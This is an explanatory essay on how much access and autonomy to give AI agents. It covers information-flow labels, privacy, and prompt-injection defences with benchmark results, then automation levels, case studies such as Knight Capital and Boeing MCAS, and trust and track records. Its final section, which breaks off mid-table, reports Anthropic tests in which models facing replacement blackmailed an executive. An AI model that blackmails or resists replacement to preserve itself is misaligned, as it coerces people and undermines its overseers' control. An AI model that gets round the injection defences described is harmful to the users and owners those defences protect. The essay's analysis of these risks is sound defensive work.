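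Someone working at the "secret" level may read public documents but not create them. The ban applies even when the person has nothing secret to say, because the system cannot detect which sentences draw on secret material. Specially trusted users are exempt from the ban so that they can release information when there is good reason.

Similarly, an agent's system can label whatever the agent reads. If the items in its context have levels L<sub>1</sub>, …, L<sub>n</sub>, its output gets the highest level, max(L<sub>1</sub>, …, L<sub>n</sub>), and it may write only to places at that level or above. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) also considers labels that list the people allowed to read an item. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ana and Cara may read another, then only Ana may see a text based on both. The same system labels each item as trusted or untrusted, which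 makes it possible to apply a rule Kenneth Biba published in 1977, that untrustworthy data should not influence actions that require trustworthy data. Together, the two kinds of label address both risks in the trifecta, because strangers' text can't direct sensitive actions and private data can't flow to outsiders.

An agent accumulates labels as it reads, so after a morning of varied reading it may be unable to write to anyone but its owner. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a remedy that uses two models. One plans the work and never sees untrusted content, while the other reads that content but can't choose actions. Because the planner's context stays clean, it is free to do more. Even so, some tasks consist of releasing sensitive information to the right person, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that conservative rules can block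 them.

### Health, money and messages

A diagnosis is appropriate in a letter to a psychiatrist but not in one to a landlord. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity accounts for this difference, which a level of secrecy can't express. As *Capable but Careless* (2026) summarises the theory, people share information in a context that has norms about who may receive it, in what form and for what purpose. Violating those norms breaches privacy, even if everyone involved had permission to read the data.

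Suppose an AI assistant has access to a woman's health records, bank account and messages. When she applies for a loan, it should give the bank her income but not her medical history. When it helps her write to her psychiatrist, it should include that history. If she asks it to arrange dinner with a friend, it might need to know what she can afford, but the friend only needs the name of the restaurant. She could give it the same read permissions for all three tasks, because the difference between them is what it should pass on.

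There are too many of these rules to write by hand. The benchmark CIMemories has ten invented people, each with 49 tasks and an average of 147 personal details, which makes about 7,200 decisions per person about whether a detail is appropriate for a task. GPT-5, a language model, made these decisions for the benchmark, so a high score partly reflects agreement with GPT-5 about what is appropriate to share. *Loose Lips* (2026) extends the benchmark to conversations between two agents. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which also uses it, gives the loan application as an example of a task where income is necessary and medical history is inappropriate.

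The woman can agree to the use of her own records, but her messages also contain other people's secrets, and her consent can't change what those people agreed to. Suppose a friend has written to her about a miscarriage. The friend probably expects her to keep the message and perhaps to search for it later, but is much less likely to expect a machine to store the fact permanently, combine it with other people's messages, or allude to it when writing to a mutual acquaintance.

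It is impractical for an assistant to ask permission from everyone who has ever written to its user, but an assistant banned from reading their messages would be useless for correspondence. A reasonable compromise is to let it use other people's information to help the user with the matter they wrote about, but require their agreement before it passes anything sensitive to a third person. Shim and colleagues build something like this into their design by labelling sensitive records with their owner, so that the person with a diagnosis, rather than the assistant's user, decides whether someone else learns of it. Group chats and family photographs would be harder to label. An assistant can also infer things about people that they never told its user, which makes the problem worse. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) found that only 5.8% of the published research on privacy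 and language models dealt with such indirect inference.

### What an agent loses by knowing less

Withholding information can also lead an AI to make mistakes. An assistant that can't see its user's health records may book a restaurant that serves nothing she can eat, and one that can't read last month's messages may offer a customer a discount that a colleague has already refused. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites research in which access to users' past records improved a model's personalised answers across several tasks. It also warns that combining records can do harm even if the model never repeats any of them word for word. Christodorescu and colleagues see a basic conflict between privacy and agents' usefulness, because more access tends to improve performance.

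Girrens and Wang measured one version of this trade-off. Their agent plans its work from short descriptions of what it has stored, without seeing the contents. Letting the planner see the contents raised the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 65.9%. Completion rose from 56.2% to 81.3% on banking tasks but fell from 70% to 50% on travel tasks, of which there were only 20. Successful attacks rose from 0.3% to 0.6%, but the researchers say their attack hardly tested instructions planted in memory for later use. The uneven benefit is a reason to decide task by task how much the planner may see.

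### Leakage measured against usefulness

Like Noyan's exposure score, a leakage figure means little without a measure of how much work still gets done. Shim and colleagues compared six defences in 105 scenarios, running each three times. Five let a language model decide what to share. The sixth, their own FlowSeal, puts every attempt to write or share something through a check outside the agent. A separate model, isolated from the conversation, compares the proposed text with the protected records.

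| Defence | Sensitive items leaked to the shared page | Ordinary requests met | Authorised sharing completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to check consent | 31.8% | 75.9% | 63.2% |
| Step-by-step consent and identity checks | 52.2% | 44.7% | 66.6% |
| The same checks, further refined | 51.8% | 60.7% | 61.0% |
| General privacy instructions | 89.9% | 56.8% | not tested |
| A model that screens outgoing text | 62.2% | 25.1% | 85.6% |
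| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% | 32.7% |

FlowSeal appears to have little downside except in the last column. The ordinary requests, such as asking for general advice on co-parenting, never required sensitive information. In the last test, Emily's request was legitimate and Mark would agree if asked, so the agent should have shared the information. FlowSeal's agent did so in only about a third of cases, mainly because it asked for his consent less often. The researchers did not test prompt injection.

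Other experiments do measure defences against prompt injection, often with AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks involving office work, messaging, travel and banking. How much the defences reduce task completion varies widely. Girrens and Wang started with an agent that plans everything before it reads anything, and only four of 949 attacks on it succeeded. Adding strict labels stopped those four, but cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 53.0% to 29.0%. In *AutoDojo*, a filter for hostile text reduced the success rate of a standard attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero, while task completion fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks tailored to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

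*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls from outside the model. A standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and one adapted to the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. Adapting the attack therefore didn't help in this test, but the paper tried only one handmade adaptive attack. Task completion under attack fell from 47.5% to 20.8% on messaging tasks and from 56.3% to 28.5% on office tasks. The agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

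Some papers report defenses that interfere much less with the agent's work. *AgentVisor* (2026) cut the success rate of the strongest indirect attack it tested from 45.14% to 0.69%, and the agent still completed 63% to 78% of tasks under indirect attacks. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), separating the model that plans from the one that reads stopped every leak while keeping 90% of the agent's usefulness. A list of approved destinations also stopped every leak, but it blocked legitimate messages to anywhere else. *LivePI* (2026) reports no successful attacks after adding seven custom rules, which blocked 0.11% of actions in normal work and sent 0.89% for review. But it measured normal work on a separate set of 123 tasks, so those figures may not show how much the rules interfere with work in the settings they were written for, such as managing crypto wallets and firewalls.

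These percentages come from different models, tasks and attacks, so they don't provide a fair ranking of the defences. Much of the variation probably depends on how often a task needs outside information to decide a sensitive action. In Girrens and Wang's tests, about 53% of runs stopped at the label check, typically because the plan would have used outside text in a sensitive action. Paying an invoice always does this, since the account number comes from the supplier. The researchers suggest labelling individual fields and raising trust in a field only after an explicit check. An owner could then confirm a supplier's account number once, by telephone, and let the agent use it while still treating the rest of the invoice as untrusted.

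## What an AI is allowed to operate

After an owner confirms a supplier's account number, someone must still decide whether the agent pays the invoice or only prepares the payment for a person to make. Engineers were dividing decisions between people and computers long before language models existed. In the 1978 report *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how people on the surface could control underwater vehicles over a poor communication link. The report included a ten-level scale of automation, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts without taking instructions from people.

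### From advising to acting

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a tidier version of the scale in 2000. The last column below applies it to an invoice.

| Level | What the computer does | Paying an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A clerk does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Lists every way to handle the invoice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Offers "pay now" or "query the price" |
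| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends paying now |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Pays once the clerk agrees |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Pays in an hour unless the clerk objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Pays and sends the clerk a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Pays, and the clerk can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Pays, and reports only what it selects |
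| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Pays, and the clerk has no say |

Up to level 4, the agent doesn't need access that lets it move money. From level 5 it does, and because access is separate from autonomy, it needs the same access at level 5 as at level 10. These levels differ in the check before payment, which something other than the agent should enforce. If the agent is responsible for asking the clerk, a hostile instruction in the invoice might persuade it not to ask.

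Levels 5 and 6 also differ in what happens when no one responds. If the clerk is at lunch, a payment waits at level 5 but goes out at level 6.

A single level of automation can't describe most real systems, because a computer may do a lot of one part of a job and none of another. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the work into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A company could let an agent collect every invoice and match each one to an order without help, but have a clerk decide whether to pay and make the payment. The researchers wanted designers to set each level by its likely effect on the people involved, such as whether they would still understand what was happening and keep their skills. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do.

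The scale provides a good vocabulary, but it may not predict how people and machines will perform together. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex industrial processes, report that models of this kind have been of little use for such predictions. If an owner picks level 5 because it sounds safe, the arrangement therefore still needs testing. A later section covers how well people check what a machine proposes.

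### An AI that only answers questions

The most cautious grant seems to be level 4 or below, where the AI can't operate anything. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines an extreme version called an oracle, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. The oracle they had in mind was a future system far more intelligent than people, whose goals might be flawed, so they considered ways to contain it, such as isolating its computer and resetting it after each conversation. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

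The main weakness of an oracle is that people act on its answers. If someone asks it for a program and runs it, the program has whatever permissions that person has. If a plant engineer asks which valve to open and then opens it, the oracle has influenced the valve without access to any controls. Its effective authority includes whatever people will reliably do on its advice. A person who can easily check an answer, say by multiplying two numbers to confirm a factorisation, gives the oracle very little authority this way. A twenty-year investment plan is much harder to check.

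*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 UK residents, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had talked to GPT-4o said they had followed its advice, although the researchers had told them that it came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice, and more than 60% followed advice that the researchers' software rated as high or very high stakes.

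These figures are less alarming than they look. In a comparison group that talked about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so the measure probably includes a good deal of casual agreement. Participants reported their own behavior, and nobody checked it. The advice was also mostly sound. A filter replaced harmful messages before anyone saw them, though only 0.09% of messages needed it. Following good advice is not a mistake, and the trial can't show whether participants would have noticed bad advice. It does show that access to personal information slightly increases a model's influence. When the model had participants' details and survey answers, the share who said they followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%.

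In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured influence more directly. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two AI-recommended portfolios, one risky and one cautious, and could revise their choice. Two OpenAI models had produced these portfolios from the same information about the products.

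The researchers scored every final portfolio on a scale where the cautious recommendation is 0 and the risky one is 1. People shown the risky advice scored about 0.37 higher on average than people shown the cautious advice, which means about 37% of the difference in advice carried through to their choices. 81% of participants changed their portfolios, and those who did moved about halfway towards the recommendation on average. The advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably improve their return for that risk.

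So people give considerable weight to their own first choice rather than simply obeying. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. In the pension experiment, however, adding a short rationale made no detectable difference. Partial influence can still matter a lot when one system advises many people. An adviser that moves a million savers a third of the way towards a risky portfolio shifts a great deal of money, even if it has no permission to trade.

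An oracle is safer than an agent with the same abilities mainly because a person decides whether to act on its answers. This protection depends on that person having the time, knowledge and inclination to refuse. If a company tells staff to carry out the AI's recommendations without question, the AI works more like an agent, whatever the software's settings.

### Machines that finish before anyone can stop them

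The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960, he observed that people may in principle be able to understand and correct a machine but do so too slowly for it to matter, just as a driver may see a wall and brake but still hit it. If a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that nobody can intervene before it has finished, Wiener wrote, its users had "better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really want.

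Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program was one of Wiener's examples, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and does only what people have instructed it to do, or what follows from those instructions. This is a fair objection to the idea that machines might rebel, but it doesn't address the argument about speed, which applies equally to a machine that carries out a mistaken instruction exactly.

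When damage builds up at a steady rate, the loss is roughly

loss = rate of damage × (time to notice + time to understand + time to stop).

An owner can reduce any of these, but the first two depend largely on people, who don't get faster when the system does. If an upgrade makes a system ten times faster and staff take as long as before to respond, the worst-case loss is ten times larger. The alternative is a limit that takes effect automatically, even if nobody yet understands what has gone wrong.

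On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American stock trading firm, had no such limit in the right place. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, described what happened in an order of October 2013:

1. Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
2. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function. Knight had stopped using this function in 2003 but had never removed it.
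3. When the market opened, the missed server treated customers' orders as instructions to run the old function. That function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the part that kept count in 2005 and had not tested the old function afterwards. It kept sending orders.
4. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running the old function too.

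Knight's system was handling 212 small customer orders. In about 45 minutes, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. The firm lost more than $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty to settle the SEC's charges.

Knight had warnings before the market opened. An internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. The account where the unwanted shares built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

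No AI was involved, and a better model would not have helped. Knight's software was ordinary code that people had written and could read, but they still couldn't understand it in time. The intervention in step 4 made things worse, which is why "a person can always intervene" is weak reassurance. The case shows that authority and speed are enough to produce a huge loss without a hostile instruction or unusual intelligence. It doesn't show how often such failures happen, because many firms trade at this speed without one. A working $2 million limit would not have depended on anyone finding the fault first.

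### AI in industrial plants

Operational technology means computers that run physical processes in places such as power plants, waterworks and factories. Losses there may include a burst pipe or an injured worker. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) led the writing.

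The agencies describe plants using the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing industrial computers into layers by how close they are to the physical process.

| Layer | What it contains | Possible uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and devices that move things | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Controllers for a single process or machine | Small, pre-trained models that spot anomalies or help maintain a safe state |
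| 2 | Screens and systems for supervising a process | Detecting early signs of faulty equipment |
| 3 | Systems for supervising a whole site | Predicting maintenance and advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that analyse exported data or improve workflows |

Predictive models, which are trained for a narrow job such as recognising a failing bearing, typically work in layers 0 to 3. Language models typically belong in layers 4 and 5, where their mistakes can't directly move a valve. A system's layer is a guide to the consequences of its mistakes, but a connection between layers can undo the separation. An agent in the business network has access to layer 1 if it can log in to a controller.

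For this reason CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer arrangements in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no standing access to the plant. A waterworks that wants an AI to predict pump failures, for example, can copy pressure and vibration readings to a separate computer every few minutes, and the AI can analyse the copies there. An attacker who takes over the AI gets the readings but no route to the pumps. In the agencies' own example, a fictional operator wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and reduce downtime by 25%. A system with read-only access to plant data recommends maintenance, and staff can put its recommendations through the process they already use to approve changes. If the AI is wrong, the most likely result is that someone replaces a part too soon.

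Exporting data also carries risks, because network diagrams and safety information stay useful to attackers for years, and collecting operational data in one place makes it a better target. The agencies therefore want owners to control who can see the data and where suppliers store it. A routine purchase may also give a plant an AI with outside access, since some industrial devices now come with AI built in and some of these require an internet connection. The agencies recommend that owners ask suppliers to disclose these features and let the operator switch them off.

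When an AI helps run a process, the agencies want the plant to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI's output drops below a set standard. This needs planning, because people who rely on an AI may lose the skill to run the equipment without it. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. They also advise limiting active control by AI without a person involved. They warn that trouble can escalate before operators become aware of it, which is the same problem Wiener raised.

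Their firmest judgment is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, meaning decisions that protect people and property from physical harm, such as whether to shut down a boiler when its pressure rises. Their reason is that these models may not be reliable enough and can produce plausible but false information. A model that produces a false normal pressure reading could leave a dangerous boiler running.

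This is an expert judgment, and the agencies don't give a failure rate to support it. Better models could weaken the argument about false information. But a safety system must also respond within a strict time limit and pass certification, and the agencies doubt that AI systems can yet meet either standard. They don't object to automatic safety systems as such, and their broad definition of AI even includes some of the rule-based systems that already shut down equipment. Engineers can examine and test the fixed rules in those systems, so a plant that replaced one with a language model would lose a great deal of assurance for little obvious benefit.

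### Google's cooling systems

Google has given a learning system direct control of the cooling equipment in its data centres, and says it has worked well. Cooling a data centre takes a lot of electricity. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced that a system trained on past sensor readings had reduced the energy used for cooling by 40%. The system made recommendations, and operators decided whether to carry them out. They found that this took too much effort, so Google moved to direct control, which it described in August 2018.

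Every five minutes the newer system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the best combination that satisfied the safety limits. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It checked the remaining actions against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's local control system then checked the instructions against its own limits. Staff could switch off AI control at any time, which returned the site to conventional rules.

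Google reported average savings of about 30%, up from about 12% when the system first took control. Google had kept the system within a narrower range than it might have, accepting smaller savings in exchange for reliability. The gap between the 40% and 30% figures doesn't measure how much these limits reduced savings, because the figures come from different arrangements. A later trial suggests that savings vary a lot by building. In 2022 Jerry Luo and colleagues reported that a related method saved about 9% at one commercial site and 13% at another.

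Google's cooling system is good evidence that a learning system can control equipment usefully when engineers know the safe range and can enforce it separately. Cooling also suits this approach because temperatures in a large building usually change slowly enough for a second system to respond. However, the figures are Google's own, and we can infer little from this case about language-model agents. Such agents may read strangers' emails or solve a problem in a way their designers hadn't considered, while the cooling system only read numbers from sensors and chose among known settings.

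### Boeing's MCAS

Boeing gave a much simpler system control over the horizontal tail of its 737 MAX airliner. The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software that tilted the tail to push the nose down. It was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high.

MCAS originally acted only when both the angle of attack and the force of the manoeuvre were high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. During development, Boeing extended it to slower flight, dropped the requirement for high force, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees for each activation. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. A single bad sensor could now cause MCAS to push the nose down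 repeatedly, moving the tail up to about four times as far each time as the original limit allowed.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that one angle-of-attack sensor had been reading 21 degrees too high. The faulty reading activated MCAS, an automated flight control system, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

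Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation of MCAS. In September 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic. The expanded system could complete its full 2.5-degree movement in a little over nine seconds. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

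Human intervention did work once. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moves the tail, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but they were flying very fast and couldn't move the tail by hand, which was the fallback once the motor was off. They appear to have turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

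Before the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration required changes to its automated flight-control function, MCAS. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once for each event, and can't move the tail further than pilots can counteract with the control column. Comparing the sensors makes a mistaken activation less likely, and the other two changes limit its effect.

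MCAS didn't learn, so the accidents aren't evidence about whether learning systems are trustworthy. It followed rules that its engineers understood and responded to the reading it received as they had designed it to. The accidents show that conventional automation can be unsafe even when people can inspect it. They also show what can go wrong when a designer widens a system's authority without re-examining its inputs and the people expected to correct it. The same could happen if an owner lets an agent make larger payments but still has it rely on a single document to decide whom to pay.

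Google's system had much more complicated software than MCAS, and nobody could have predicted all its choices by reading its code. But a separate system checked those choices against limits, and a mistake would probably have caused overheating or wasted electricity. MCAS was predictable, but a wrong sensor reading could put an aircraft into a dive. So how well people understand a system is only part of the case for letting it operate a machine.

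### Nuclear weapons

Several governments have said that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. About 60 countries endorsed similar wording at a conference on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, though China did not.

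On 16 November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. The following month, the United States wrote into its annual defence law a policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia were among the states that voted against it.

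The Lima statement is narrower than the 2022 pledge. It covers the decision to use the weapons but doesn't mention the information behind that decision. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, a state could automate the gathering and analysis of warnings almost completely, leave the choice to a president, and still comply with the statement. Such a system would never launch a weapon, but it could falsely warn the president of an attack.

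A false warning could have led to a nuclear strike in 1983, without any AI involved. On 26 September, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the report because he thought a real attack would involve many more. He could also check it against ground radar, which had not confirmed the launch. He correctly reported a false alarm.

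The Lima statement doesn't define human control or provide any way to verify it. Governments have an obvious motive to make a promise that demands little of them and that nobody can check, although a public promise may still make it harder for officials to propose full automation. Speed is the greater difficulty, because an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour and a president who waits for confirmation has only minutes to decide. A faster system for analysing warnings could give the president more time, but this would help only if the president were willing to use it to question the system's findings.

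## What would justify trusting an AI with access

Petrov doubted the satellite system for reasons he could have explained to anyone. Someone who gives an AI access likewise needs reasons to expect it to behave properly. Limiting the damage it can do makes those reasons less important, but seldom unnecessary. An owner who lets an agent pay invoices of up to £500 has capped each loss but still needs most of the payments to be right.

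### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, whatever anybody thinks of it. Reliance is behaviour, such as handing over a task. Each can occur without the others. For example, a clerk may use a tool all day because her employer insists on it, without trusting it.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives a widely used definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. On this definition, control can take the place of trust. In one of the paper's examples, an employee cooperates with a colleague he doesn't trust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. Similarly, the user who gave the coding assistant a read-only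 token for one public repository relies on the assistant but risks so little that he hardly needs to trust it.

Predictability isn't enough to justify trust either. Mayer and colleagues describe a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. His employees can predict the punishment, so they keep such news from him. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, was also predictable without being trustworthy.

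Philosophers also distinguish trust from mere reliance. Annette Baier observed in 1986 that Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. Mayer and colleagues likewise limit their definition of trust to parties that seem to act of their own will, and people disagree about whether an AI does. An owner can decide about access without settling this, because "trusting the AI" can mean expecting it to act as the owner wants in situations where it could do harm.

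*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) applied this research to machines. It examined calibration, meaning how well people's trust in a system matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads people to misuse automation. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads people to reject automation that would help, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers.

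Trust can also be too general. Lee and See use "functional specificity" to mean how far a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions. If an owner lets an agent pay suppliers because it has written good summaries for a month, the owner's trust lacks this specificity. Calibrated trust therefore has to match how reliable the system is at each task, and someone can trust an agent with one permission and not another.

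### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues name three grounds for trusting someone. Ability is skill in a particular area. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts them, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. These qualities can vary separately, so a brilliant and honest manager may still not care about a particular employee.

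Ability carries over to AI with little change. It is specific to a task, and people can measure it.

Integrity partly carries over to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their models should behave, so an owner can compare a model's conduct with stated principles. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has published nothing comparable for its Gemini models. But these documents describe what the developer wants, which may differ from what training produced. The owner must also accept the principles. Many employers would not give email access to an agent that consistently put the public interest above its user's instructions, even though such an agent would have principles.

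Benevolence is the hardest ground for trust to transfer from people to AI. Mayer and colleagues illustrate it with a mentor who is attached to a junior colleague and helps them without reward, and nobody knows how to establish that a language model has such an attachment. Lee and See replace benevolence with "purpose", meaning whether people are using the automation for what its designers intended. This works for an autopilot but less well for a language model, which picks up tendencies from its training that nobody chose.

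Lee and See also replace ability with "performance" (what the system does) and integrity with "process" (how it works). They cite research suggesting that trust based only on performance is more fragile than trust based on an understanding of motives. This seems reasonable, because past performance covers only the situations that have come up, while understanding how a system works or what it aims at would help predict what it will do in new ones. Unfortunately, a language model's performance is much easier to observe than how it works or what it aims at.

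### What a clean record can show

The user who gave her assistant a classic token trusted the assistant because it had worked for six months without trouble. Suppose it did 300 tasks in that time. How strongly does that record support trusting it with the token?

Assume that the agent fails each task with the same unknown probability *p*, and that the tasks are independent, so a failure on one makes failure on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, find the value of *p* that would give a clean record only a 5% chance:

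(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an assistant completes *n* tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 tasks, the bound is 1%. The assistant's actual failure rate may be much lower, or even zero. But if it failed on average once in every hundred tasks, about one user in twenty would still see no failures in 300 tasks.

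| Tasks without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 100 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 month |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 months |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | More than 8 years |

Whether 1% is good enough depends on the task. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 payments a day would get ten wrong. At 1 in 100,000, it would get one wrong about every three months. To show that the agent meets the stricter target, its owner would need to run 300,000 tasks without a failure. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the owner would need roughly 470,000 tasks in total.

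The calculation also assumes that the owner notices failures. The owner may discover a wrong payment within a week but never learn of a leaked diagnosis, so six months without a reported problem sometimes means that nobody checked for one.

Other assumptions often break down too.

The bound applies only to tasks like those in the record. Three hundred good summaries are weak evidence that an AI will handle payments well, and an unusual case within a familiar job may differ from past cases in ways that affect how well the AI performs.

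**Model updates.** When a developer replaces the model, the track record describes a system the owner no longer uses. Some of the evidence still applies, since a new version usually resembles the old one, but strictly the count starts again. Changing the agent's tools or instructions has a similar effect. At 100 tasks a day, collecting 300,000 would take more than eight years, and no model is likely to stay in service that long.

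Running a thousand copies of an agent can cut the time needed to complete 300,000 tasks to a few days, but copies of the same model have the same weaknesses. If a large supplier adopts an invoice format that confuses the model, every copy may make the same mistake on the same morning, which a thousand clerks would rarely do. The rule limits the average failure rate, but failures that happen together can cause a far larger loss than one would expect from the average.

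**Adversaries.** An agent's record in ordinary use, however long, doesn't measure its resistance to attack, because nobody is choosing its tasks to make it fail. Suppose one email in 100,000 happens to contain wording that hijacks the agent. A long, accurate record would probably show a tiny failure rate. But an attacker who discovers the wording can put it in every email they send, and the agent will fail on close to 100% of those.

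A record of use is the strongest evidence for trusting an AI when the work is frequent and repetitive, the model stays the same, and mistakes soon become visible. Owners can use it to widen access in stages. It provides the least evidence about rare disasters, although that is where owners most want it.

### Reliability depends on the length of the task

People who say a model "can do" a task usually leave out how often it succeeds. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, includes the success rate in its measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes a given share of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in early 2026, the horizon is at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 3 hours at 80%.

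Both figures describe the same model, and which one matters depends on what happens after a failure. A model that succeeds half the time is useful if someone can easily check its results and discard the bad ones, as a programmer can by running tests on code. An agent that works unattended on live accounts needs to succeed far more than 80% of the time.

METR assumes that the odds of success fall steadily each time a task doubles in length. Extending its curve through these two points gives a horizon of roughly four minutes at 99%. This calculation is crude, and METR has not published it. The 16-hour figure is only a lower limit, because METR considers its present tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. A curve fitted to middling success rates may also be wrong near the extremes. Still, the calculation suggests that a long horizon can become much shorter when the work can't tolerate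 mistakes.

A failure in these tests means the model didn't complete the task, which could be harmless if the agent stops and reports that it is stuck. The horizon measures ability, and is weak evidence of what a model does when its instructions conflict with something else.

### Agentic Misalignment

Tests before release can examine rare and dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen. In June 2025 Anthropic published the best-known tests of this kind, *Agentic Misalignment*, which placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, each model was told that a company had bought it to work as an autonomous email agent. It was given a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing, and access to the company's email archive.

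In the main scenario, the emails revealed that the company was about to replace the model, and that the person responsible was having an affair. The model could keep its place by threatening to expose him. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports how often some leading models did so:

| Model | Runs that ended in blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
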